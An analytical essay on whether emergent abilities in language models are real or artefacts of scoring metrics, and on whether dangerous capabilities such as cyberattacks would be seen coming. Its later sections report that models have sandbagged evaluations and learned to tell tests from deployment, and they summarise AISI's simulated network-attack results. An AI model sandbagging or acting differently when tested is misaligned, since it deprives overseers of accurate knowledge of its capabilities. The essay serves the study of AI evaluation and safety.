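There is a good case that gradual improvement means nothing new appears. In the invented ten-token example, the 10-billion-parameter model gets 61% of its tokens right and the 1,000-billion model gets 88%. Models between those sizes only have to make fewer mistakes, without starting to work differently. Saying that the larger model can do ten-token sums and the smaller one can't depends on a chosen pass mark, and a different pass mark would put the start of the ability at a different size. With enough test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model that Schaeffer and colleagues tested beat chance at adding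 four-digit numbers, so a trace of the ability was there before the jump. A "new" ability would then be an existing one that had reached the chosen pass mark. Schaeffer's remark to Stanford HAI about the lack of evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts" fits this view well. Anyone who thinks a large model is more than an accumulation of small improvements ought to be able to say what else it has.

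The argument conflates two invalid inferences. Gradual improvement doesn't imply that nothing new appeared, and an ability can exist even if the metric caused the unpredictability.

### The athlete and the hurdle

Gradual change can produce something new because small differences add up, and two things can differ even if there is no sharp boundary between them. Inferring from gradual change that nothing is new resembles an old puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no amount of sand can be a heap, even though heaps exist.

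A Windows on Theory post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak uses the example of an athlete jumping a one-metre hurdle. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose her jumps vary around her average height in a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them within 5 centimetres of it. When her average is 80 centimetres, she clears the hurdle about three times in 100,000 attempts. At 90 centimetres she clears it 2% of the time, at 100 centimetres half the time, and at 110 centimetres 98% of the time. Her average rose by the same amount at each stage, and her technique may not have changed at all, but she went from being practically unable to clear the hurdle to clearing it almost every time.

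Barak doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because on tasks that require a series of correct steps, one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong too.

The one-metre height of a hurdle is arbitrary, as a defender of the strong view could object, but many of the thresholds that matter for language models are less arbitrary. A computer program either produces the right output or doesn't, and one false step makes a proof invalid. Such tasks don't require a chosen pass mark for a single answer, although someone still has to decide how often a model must succeed before we say it "can" do the task.

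According to Quanta Magazine, nobody disputes that larger models can do more, and the Stanford group expects the models' added complexity to help with harder and more varied problems.

The view that gradual improvement means nothing new appears is partly right. If improvement is gradual, there is no exact size at which GPT-3 learned to add, and the larger model may only be doing the same thing better.

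### Surprise is about the forecaster

Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable. By that definition, a change that proves gradual and predictable was never an emergent ability, but it is a mistake to conclude that the ability itself does not exist.

A large model can have an ability whether or not its success surprises anyone. Suppose two developers test the same small models and then the same large one. The first gives each small model 100 questions and sees no correct answers. The second gives each of them 10,000 questions, finds a low but rising success rate, and extends the trend. The large model's success surprises only the first developer, but whether it has the ability can't depend on how carefully either of them tested the small models.

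A model can also have an ability that nobody has looked for. Wei points out that nobody has tested models on every possible task, so the full range of abilities that have emerged is unknown.

Researchers can misjudge what a model needs to do better on a benchmark. One example is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change, according to a survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues. The survey also covers TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering whose creators selected questions to defeat GPT-3. The table lists these cases with some from earlier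 sections.

| Ability and model | Shape of the curve | Forecast | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, GPT-4 | Gradual, on a log scale | Accurate for most groups of problems | Yes |
| Tasks with "accelerated emergence" in the repeated-sampling study | Gradual, but speeding up | Too low under the usual law | Yes |
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Abrupt | None | Yes, at 175 billion parameters |
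| Word in Context, PaLM | Abrupt | None, and researchers had suspected GPT-3's design | Yes, at 540 billion parameters |
| Word in Context, GPT-3 with one example | Flat | None | No |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-3 | Flat | Failure expected, given how the questions were chosen | No |

Some of the abilities that are present arrived gradually and others abruptly. Some were forecast correctly, some incorrectly, and some not at all. A better forecast would have changed the third column of the table but not the last.

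A high test score is imperfect evidence that a model has an ability. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the model may have memorised similar examples from its training text or may rely on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. They cite abilities that researchers had called emergent but that later proved narrow or fragile. In their view, nobody has conclusively verified that the abilities in these debates are new or that simpler models lack them. These concerns are a better reason than a smooth curve to doubt that an ability is new, because they are about what the model can do rather than how its score rose.

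### Smooth averages with abrupt parts

An average can improve smoothly while its parts improve in many small jumps, so the strong view is also wrong to assume that smooth improvement overall means smooth improvement in each part. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that scaling laws may come from averaging over many such jumps.

One hypothesis is that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta after the units of energy in physics. A quantum might be a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list, and the network has either learned it or not. Some quanta help with more of the text than others, so a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, and a larger network also learns less useful ones.

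To get a scaling law from this, they assume that the share of text on which the kth most useful quantum helps falls as a power of k:

share of text ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose a network has learned the first n quanta, and each one lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps. The loss that the network could still remove comes from all the quanta it hasn't learned. Adding up their shares gives

remaining loss ∝ n^(−α)

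If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta, n, is proportional to the size of the network, so the remaining loss is a power law in size. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, doubling n multiplies the remaining loss by 0.95, as doubling the size does in their scaling law. The average loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each quantum all at once.

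Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to check that a smooth average can hide abrupt gains on subtasks. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network had to tell whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Extra bits told the network which subtask it faced. From the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common subtask should make up about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. As they increased the network's size or its training data, the average loss followed a power law, but each subtask had a rough threshold below which the networks failed and above which they succeeded. When a network moves from guessing to perfect answers on the hundredth most common subtask, its overall accuracy rises by less than 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to see on a graph of the average.

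In this dataset, the jumps are in the loss on each subtask, so replacing accuracy with a continuous metric would not remove them.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. The researchers measured how well seven Pythia models predicted about 10 million tokens of text. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. This fits the hypothesis if most tokens depend on many quanta, but it would also fit if there were no quanta and learning were smooth. Even the sharp drops might be noise, since the researchers did not have several training runs at each size to compare.

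Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta by grouping tokens that seemed to rely on the same parts of the smallest model. Many groups reflected a recognisable skill. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, close to the predicted −1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory. They call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption". A later paper, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), keeps the quanta but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

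The quanta hypothesis shows that a smooth scaling law is compatible with language models gaining abilities in jumps, but not that they gain them that way. This matters more for the mirage paper's derivation, which starts from smoothly falling loss, than for its GPT-3 experiments, which measured partial credit on the arithmetic itself.

These abilities could be predictable even if they appeared abruptly. In the data-limited version of the theory, a network learns a quantum once it has seen enough examples in which that quantum is useful. If a skill helps with one training example in a billion and the network needs a thousand such examples, it should learn the skill after about a trillion examples. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a capability this way if they could estimate how often the skill would help. This frequency would be hard to estimate for a skill nobody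 has thought of.

### Abrupt scores with gradual progress inside

The opposite can happen too. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a single odd-or-even problem of the same kind. The network is trained on random bit strings, each with a label that depends on a few of its bits, and has to learn which bits those are. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible combinations.

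Knowing only some of the relevant bits does not improve accuracy in this problem. If the network has identified two of the three, the label still depends on the third, which is as random as a coin toss, so predictions from the other two are right exactly half the time. By contrast, a model that gets two out of three digits right makes visible progress in edit distance.

In almost every type of network that Barak and colleagues tried, performance stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then improved rapidly. The loss, which is a continuous measure, had the same long plateau as accuracy. It looked as if the networks were searching at random until they found a solution by chance.

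Several observations count against the idea that the networks succeed by luck. In a million random trials of one setup, no network succeeded very early, though a few would have if they were searching at random. Networks that started from the same weights took similar amounts of time to succeed, even when they saw different training examples. The distance between the weights and their starting values rose steadily during the plateau, and it distinguished networks learning a real pattern from networks training on noise. The researchers also proved that an idealised network has an error rate of at least 49% for nearly all of the time before it succeeds.

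This supports the idea that steady progress can lie behind a jump, but it counts against the idea that better scoring will always reveal that progress. Schaeffer and colleagues smoothed their curves by rescoring the models' outputs. In the parity problem, neither accuracy nor loss shows the progress during the plateau, and the researchers who studied it had to look at the weights.

Before the jump, the network's answers are no better than coin tosses, and afterwards they are right. It would also be odd, then, to say that the network could solve the problem all along, even though it was making real progress before the jump.

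The experiments by Barak and colleagues mostly concern longer training, whereas the mirage debate is about larger models. In a test of size, wider networks learned faster only up to a point. Barak and colleagues describe their setting as heavily idealised and leave open whether real language tasks contain problems like the one they studied.

### Reasoning in steps

Wei's favourite example of a qualitative change is chain-of-thought prompting. The user shows a model example questions with the reasoning written out, rather than just the answers, and the model then writes out its own reasoning. According to Wei, small models do worse this way than when they answer directly, while large models do much better.

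The original evidence comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which tested five groups of models, mostly with eight worked examples per prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only at around 100 billion parameters, and smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but on single-step problems it helped very little or lowered scores.

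A technique that goes from harmful to helpful looks like more than a quantitative improvement. But two gradual improvements can produce the same reversal. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and a model that writes them out is right only if it gets all four right. These numbers are invented:

| Chance of getting each step right | Score with written steps | Score with a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
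| 40% | 3% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 8% |
| 70% | 24% | 12% |
| 90% | 66% | 18% |

Writing out the steps lowers accuracy for the first two models and raises it for the last two, though only the reliability of each step and of direct answers improves in the table. So this reversal alone doesn't show that larger models reason by a new procedure.

Wei, Tay and colleagues anticipated part of this explanation and objected that strict marking of final answers can't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps "suddenly emerges to above random". If step quality does emerge suddenly, the first column of the table is wrong to show it improving gradually. But they make the point in one sentence, without measuring step quality across model sizes. The error analysis by Wei, Wang and colleagues is at least compatible with gradual improvement. In a sample of 50 wrong answers from the largest LaMDA model,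 46% of the chains of reasoning were almost correct. Scaling PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters eliminated many errors caused by a missing step or a misread question.

Other tests provide better evidence of a change in behaviour. When the researchers asked models to write a row of dots before answering, which gave them extra computation but no reasoning, the models' scores stayed close to the baseline. Scores also stayed close to the baseline when the reasoning came after the answer. The larger models apparently used the steps they wrote. A user who asks a large model for reasoning therefore gets something she didn't get from a small one, whether or not the change inside was gradual.

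The threshold of 100 billion parameters applied to particular models in 2022, not to step-by-step work in general. Wei, Tay and colleagues' own survey describes models with only 40 million parameters that did better at eight-digit addition when trained to write out intermediate results.

### A different critique: learning from the prompt

People often confuse the mirage paper's argument with two others because all three cast doubt on the word "emergent". One is in a 2024 paper by Sheng Lu and co-authors, "Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights.

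According to a brief summary by Krakauer and colleagues, the argument is that so-called emergent abilities arise because larger models become predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and because instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) makes them better at following prompts.

Lu and co-authors' explanation, that models owe their success to examples in the prompt or to instruction tuning, doesn't depend on harsh metrics. If a jump in addition performance survived every reasonable change of metric, that would count against the mirage explanation, but the model might still owe its success to the examples in the prompt. If the jump remained when researchers removed the examples and used a model without instruction tuning, that would count against Lu and co-authors' explanation, but strict scoring might still explain the jump. The GPT-3 experiments in the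 mirage paper can't show whether the jump would remain without examples, because every prompt contained two worked examples.

The two critiques also differ in what they imply about whether new abilities appear. If Lu and co-authors are right, many apparently separate abilities may be one general ability applied to many tasks. A long list of emergent abilities would then be misleading. But the large model would still do things the small one couldn't, and the general ability would still need an explanation.

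### The older meaning of emergence

The other argument concerns the older meaning of emergence in physics and the study of complex systems. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that this makes the other sciences just applied physics. "Psychology is not applied biology," he wrote. His main idea was broken symmetry, which he later described as the ability of a large group of simple objects to abandon the symmetry of the forces acting on them (American Institute of Physics, 1991). In a simple model of a magnet, for example, the forces between atoms favour no direction, but below a certain temperature the atoms line up in one direction.

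Both sides of the mirage debate cite Anderson's essay "More Is Different." Wei, Tay and colleagues trace their definition of emergence to it, and Schaeffer and colleagues open their paper with it. But Krakauer and colleagues argue that discussions of language models almost always miss its central point. In their reading, "different" refers to new large-scale variables and rules that let someone predict a system without following its parts. For example, an engineer can describe a flowing liquid by bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. Such a description can become available gradually.

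"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" gives five conditions and says that at least some of them typically hold in cases of emergence. Only one of the five involves an abrupt change, such as a phase transition. The other four are a new organisation that arises as a system grows, compressed representations inside the system, new building blocks for encoding patterns, and skills that carry over to other tasks.

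Language models are a difficult case because training adjusts every part of them to fit a vast amount of human text. Their behaviour may therefore reflect what training built in piece by piece, whereas atoms form a magnet without anyone designing the result. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that test scores can't establish emergence in a language model, so researchers have to find out what changed inside it.

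One example from Krakauer and colleagues is a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which researchers found had formed an internal representation of the board. This is closer to the older meaning of emergence than any jump on a benchmark, and it involved no increase in model size. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because another study described the network's internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on its representation of the board to predict moves.

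By this standard, an ability can be emergent even if it improves smoothly, and a sudden jump in performance isn't enough to prove emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last part is in place. Its performance jumps when somebody adds that part, but they would not call the jump emergent.

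## Whether dangerous capabilities would be seen coming

Much of the worry about emergence is that a larger model might unexpectedly become able to help people break into computer networks or build a weapon. Some readers find the mirage paper reassuring because they think that if abilities grow gradually, developers will notice a dangerous one long before it can do harm.

### Schaeffer's remark and Ng's letter

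Katharine Miller's 2023 article for Stanford HAI begins by citing an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. They warned of a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Paraphrasing Schaeffer, Miller writes that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed".

The article's last section drops the "perhaps" and is headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Miller concludes that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto it by accident. Schaeffer says it could still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". His claim is weaker than the heading, because a warning that should be available could still be missed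 if nobody looks for it or recognises it.

A year later the computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, drew a similar lesson about deception. During a game of hide-and-seek, his five-year-old daughter hid in a closet and got her three-year-old brother to say she was in the bathroom, but Ng had heard her whispering the plan. If AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, he writes, "I'm sure we will see it coming from far away". He cites the mirage paper and argues that harmful uses of AI will grow as gradually as its abilities. At the end of the letter he adds the condition that people keep monitoring their systems and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave).

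Ng compares all-or-nothing scoring to a combination lock that needs ten correct digits. Anyone who counted correct digits would see a model improving well before it could open the lock reliably.

This is a good argument because many dangerous tasks take many steps. A model will probably manage some of the steps before it manages all of them, so evaluators who give partial credit can see it getting closer. The argument also weakens one of the open letter's reasons for a pause, which was emergent capabilities. If many of the reported jumps came from harsh scoring, that reason is weaker than it looked in early 2023.

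But a real combination lock doesn't show how many digits are right, so someone who wants a warning needs a separate way of counting them. Ng's Go example also counts partly against him. He points out that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol surprised the public even though it followed years of gradual improvement. So people can be surprised by the result of a gradual process if they weren't following it.

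Improvement can also be gradual without being slow. The mirage paper's curves are gradual with respect to model size, but a warning has to come early in time. Suppose three models lie on such a curve, each ten times the size of the one before. A developer who trains them two years apart has time to react to the middle one. A developer who goes straight from the smallest to the largest gets no such warning, even though the curve is the same.

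### What a warning takes

To give early warning of a dangerous ability, evaluators need a test that measures partial progress toward it before any model has it. They also have to test models often enough, the results have to carry over to real use, and somebody has to act on them. In the mirage paper, Schaeffer and colleagues did not test any of these conditions or set out to do so.

Researchers could give partial credit for arithmetic because the right answer is a known string of digits. CSET contrasts this with an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on plans for biological attacks. Groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring the plans, and the model didn't seem to help. CSET thinks some easily measured, continuous metric might predict the scale at which a future model would help, but that it would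 not be straightforward to develop, since a plan has no answer key. According to CSET, researchers also needed time to develop and run the trials, and didn't finish until almost a year after GPT-4's release.

Artificial general intelligence would be even harder to foresee, because there is no agreed test for it and so nothing to give partial credit on. Predicting it, as Stanford HAI promises we can, would require tests of narrower abilities and someone's judgement about whether those abilities together amount to general intelligence.

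Testing often enough depends partly on access. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Outsiders may therefore first test a system some time after its developer could have. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so an evaluator who tested once a year would be comparing models whose training compute differed by about that much. A result can also become out of date without a new model, because users may find a better way to prompt the one they have. CSET adds that tests are generally better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

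Checking whether results carry over to real use is harder. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models trained to sound warm. The training made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so even a perfectly smooth benchmark curve would not have revealed the problem.

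Deception, the ability Ng chose as his example, could interfere with the testing itself. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, models have performed worse on purpose-built evaluations than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging. They also report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment. Partial credit is useful only if the score reflects what a model can do. Ng heard his daughter's plan because she whispered loudly, and a more skilful deceiver would have been quieter. This doesn't show that current models can hide a dangerous ability from a determined evaluator, but it is a reason not to assume that deception will be as easy to track as addition.

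Even a clear warning is useless if it leaves too little time to respond. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Still, some companies have acted without waiting for a performance curve to reach a particular level. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop weapons.

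### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, has come closer than most to meeting the first two conditions. It studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes one aim of this work as understanding AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

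One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Counting completed steps gives partial credit, much as counting correct digits does. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

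An all-or-nothing score would show a jump from 0% to 30%. The share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%, which is a large improvement but not the sudden appearance of an ability. So far this supports Schaeffer and Ng's argument. An evaluator who counted only complete attacks would have seen no difference between Opus 4.6 and a model that couldn't get past the first step.

A rough calculation suggests that the evaluator could have learned even more from partial credit. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first failure. To average 16 steps, a model needs about a 95% chance of getting each step right, which gives it a 22% chance of completing all 32. On that estimate, Opus 4.6 was already close to finishing the attack and may have been unlucky not to, since a model with a 22% chance of success fails ten times in a row about 9% of the time. The estimate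 is imprecise because real steps differ in difficulty, and the same calculation gives Mythos Preview a 46% chance of finishing, somewhat above what AISI observed. Still, the partial score in early 2026 was reason to expect a complete attack soon.

"Soon" turned out to be about two months, since Opus 4.6 dates from February. AISI's earlier results gave earlier but vaguer warning. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cybersecurity tasks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

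AISI also tracks how quickly abilities are growing. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends".

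Those revisions would have mattered a lot to anyone planning ahead. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, which is 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by the following May AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of its tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison is crude, since it starts from a single model and six tasks are very few. AISI also says that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction", but a planner who had treated it as one would have expected at least another year before such a result.

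The graded measures correctly showed that models were improving quickly and getting close to a complete attack, but not how quickly the next models would improve. AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster trend. Monitoring did let AISI revise its estimate within three months, but the revised trend was still too slow to match the next models.

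The May results also show three practical limits of a graded test:

- It can run out of difficulty. Success rates on AISI's longest tasks are now so high that it can calculate a task length only by capping the amount of text a model may process, at 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap there is nothing left to measure.
- An early obstacle can hide a later ability. In April Mythos Preview failed a second simulated attack, on a network that includes industrial systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.
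- The model can change under the same name. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed that second attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and the first attack in 6 of 10.

The scores also depend on how much is spent running the model. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on the 32-step attack, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. An attacker with a larger budget might do better than the published score, so in this respect the test understates the danger.

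In another respect the test overstates the model's ability, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Someone deciding how to protect a hospital or a power company would need to know that, and partial-credit scores from an undefended network cannot show it.

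A warning's usefulness also depends on how long defenders have before the ability spreads. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't be recalled after release. AISI found that a recent one trailed the leading closed models in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier releases. If that gap holds, an organisation that starts preparing when the first closed model completes an attack has roughly half a year before others can download something comparable. That is enough time to install updates but may not be enough to replace an old computer system, so it falls short of the "plenty of time" that Ng expects.

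### The view of the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues do not accept the reassuring reading. They write that specific capabilities "can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily", and that this makes planning difficult because it is hard to anticipate when a system will gain a strategically important ability. They repeat in their summary of the challenges of managing risk that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

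The *International AI Safety Report 2026* briefly acknowledges the dispute. It says that researchers cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make emergence easier to forecast, and that they disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. It cites four works for this but does not explain the argument about metrics, so a policymaker who relied on the report would not learn what the disagreement is about.

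Their main example doesn't fit the mirage paper's argument neatly. In it, models improved sharply at adding large numbers when researchers prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as models grew. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes using the same kind of prompt. Even a smooth curve from that comparison can't be used to predict a jump that comes from finding a better prompt for an existing model. Harsh scoring may still have exaggerated this jump, so the example is better evidence of a gap in the reassuring argument than of an error in the mirage paper.

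*Expert Survey* (2025), a survey of research priorities, also lists forecasting the emergence of new capabilities as an area that needs more work, so that safety measures don't fall behind. One respondent worried that such research could help people build dangerous capabilities, which might cancel out the benefit.

People have had mixed success at forecasting AI progress by judgement. CSET describes forecasting competitions with cash prizes run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021, forecasters dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much more accurate. Two rounds are too few to establish a pattern, but underestimating progress is more dangerous than overestimating it, because people who expect slow progress have less reason to prepare.

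CSET also separates forecasting test scores from forecasting what models will do in the world, which it thinks may be even harder. Someone could perfectly predict the average number of steps models complete in AISI's simulation and still be wrong about how many real companies will suffer an attack. The number of attacks also depends on who has access to the model, what they want, and how quickly companies fix their systems.

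### Harm and the shape of the curve

An ability can be dangerous even if the metric caused the jump in its score. Mythos Preview's success looks gradual when measured by counting steps, but that matters little to a network's owner, who mainly wants to know whether an attack can succeed. The all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for that question.

For some harms, a test that gives partial credit could reveal danger that a test counting only complete successes would hide. A nearly correct sum may be useless, but an intruder who gets two-thirds of the way through a network may already have read private files or damaged something. The mirage paper also recommends partial credit, though for a different reason.

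It would be just as wrong to treat a sharp curve as a sign of danger. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition and a model's sudden success at unscrambling words were both harmless. Proof that one of these jumps was real under every reasonable metric would be evidence that models can change abruptly, but not that the next abrupt change will be harmful.

Harm can also grow gradually. Bengio and colleagues describe scammers who have used cloned voices to pose as executives or family members and trick people into sending money. A cloned voice doesn't have to pass a fixed test to be harmful. If each improvement in voice cloning fools a few more people, losses could rise smoothly, and a search for sudden changes would miss them.

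Whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually matters mainly for preparation. CSET gives the example of models suddenly becoming able to find and exploit critical flaws in software, which would be harder to handle than the same ability arriving predictably. Once a model has the ability, it can do the same damage either way. But a gradual rise can leave time to repair the software first, provided that somebody is measuring the rise and the software's maintainers hear about it.

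## What the authors and their critics now both accept

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, doesn't think the mirage argument debunks them. In his blog post, he imagines a user asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23 and wanting only 38. He thinks giving 37 partial credit for being closer than −2.591 wouldn't help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding such credit would be arbitrary.

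Wei also worries about what partial credit would encourage, since researchers work on whatever raises their benchmark scores. Suppose one model gets 90% of the digits right in ten-digit sums, with independent errors. Another gets 80% of the answers completely right and every digit wrong in the rest. The first averages one wrong digit per answer and the second averages two, so the first scores better on edit distance. But the first gets only 35% of the answers completely right, and anyone who needs correct sums would choose the second.

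Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. Wei's main example is the phonetic-alphabet task, where the loss itself has a kink. The mirage paper's formula assumes that the loss falls smoothly, so it can't explain a kink.

Wei also points to tasks on which models get worse as they grow and then suddenly improve, and he doubts that another metric would make those curves smooth. For exact match, the mirage paper's formula supports him. The score rises whenever the loss falls, so a score that drops and then recovers must come from a loss that rose and then fell. His argument is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where the probability a model gives the right option can rise steadily even while a wrong option is temporarily more probable.

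Alex Tamkin similarly objected in Quanta Magazine that not all of the jumps are a mirage. He also praised the paper for isolating the contribution of each step in a multi-step task.

### Partial credit can be harsh too

Wei's other evidence is weaker. He shows BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit and still rise sharply at the same model size, but partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. BLEU, a standard score for translations, counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that an answer shares with a reference translation. A zero for any of the four lengths makes the whole score zero. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word answer that matches its reference perfectly but scores 0 because it contains no run of four words. They class BLEU as both nonlinear and discontinuous. Berti and colleagues nevertheless count a jump in BLEU on French-to-English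 translation, which Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2022, as evidence of emergence under a continuous metric.

Edit distance can jump as well. *Intuitions on language models*, a set of slides (Wei, 2024), shows three models given the same sentence to translate into Spanish. The two smaller ones repeat the English, and the third translates it. The English and Spanish sentences share no words, so if the third model's answer matches the reference, the error falls from eight word edits to none in one step. One example can't show whether the underlying change was also sudden. It may have been gradual, because a model switches from repeating to translating once the Spanish opening becomes more probable than the English one.

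### Whether the counterexamples refute the paper

A jump that appears under every metric disproves the claim that all jumps come from the metric, but not the claim that some do. In the NeurIPS text of the mirage paper, Schaeffer and colleagues make only the second claim, so they and Tamkin could both be right. The counterexamples do count against the stronger wording in the second version and in parts of the NeurIPS text.

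*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found that performance on four benchmarks rose above chance only once the loss on general text fell to about 2.2. The loss itself changes abruptly on Wei's phonetic task and in a fact-learning experiment that Berti and colleagues describe.

None of this invalidates the rescoring experiments. Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, since an answer can be one edit away from the correct one and still wrong by thousands. They are right, but the rescoring only had to show that the jump depends on the metric, and edit distance can show that without being the best way to grade sums. They also point out that the mirage paper gives no error bounds or statistical tests for the match between its formula and the GPT-3 curves, but the jump still shrank when the metric changed.

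Berti and colleagues also object to the experiment with extra test questions. Schaeffer and colleagues plot its results on a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a large rise look modest. Berti and colleagues read the graph as a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% on longer answers, and ask whether that is a significant jump. It is, and the figure's caption goes too far in saying that emergent abilities "evaporate". But the jump doesn't change the finding, from the extra questions, that the small models score above zero.

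The critics also don't dispute the paper's warning about multiple comparisons. A model that guesses every answer on 200 four-option tests of 100 questions each will average 25%, but it will score 35% or more on about three of them. A researcher who noticed only those three could report three new abilities. Testing the model again on new questions would usually expose the mistake. Wei grants that some emergent abilities may be noise but calls many others "very solid". GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is far too large to be luck, so the warning mainly applies to small jumps on short tests.

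### The agreement, claim by claim

We found no joint statement by the two sides, so we identified the points of agreement in this table by comparing texts and interviews they published separately.

| Claim | What the mirage paper's authors have written or said | What critics have written or said | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some jumps depend on the metric | A researcher can choose a metric that creates a jump or one that removes it | Wei: some tasks that look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another metric. Barak, on Windows on Theory: many abrupt curves disappear | Yes |
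| Larger models can do things that smaller ones can't | Bigger models perform better, and added complexity should help with harder problems | Wei: this is what defines an emergent ability | Yes, though the authors add that small models may score slightly above zero |
| Some jumps are real | Some abilities "might genuinely be abruptly appearing" | Wei: many cases are very solid. Tamkin, in Quanta Magazine: not all jumps are a mirage | In part: the authors allow for real jumps, and the critics say they exist |
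| Specific capabilities are hard to forecast | Predicting them from scale has "remained elusive" | Wei: extrapolating from smaller models doesn't predict emergence. Li, in Quanta Magazine: the abilities are "still unpredictable" | Yes, though Koyejo thinks people underrate how predictable they are |

The two groups never disagreed much. Tatsunori Hashimoto, a Stanford professor who co-wrote the emergent abilities paper with Wei, discussed the dispute with both sides. Schaeffer and colleagues thank him for feedback on the mirage paper, and Wei thanks him in his post responding to it.

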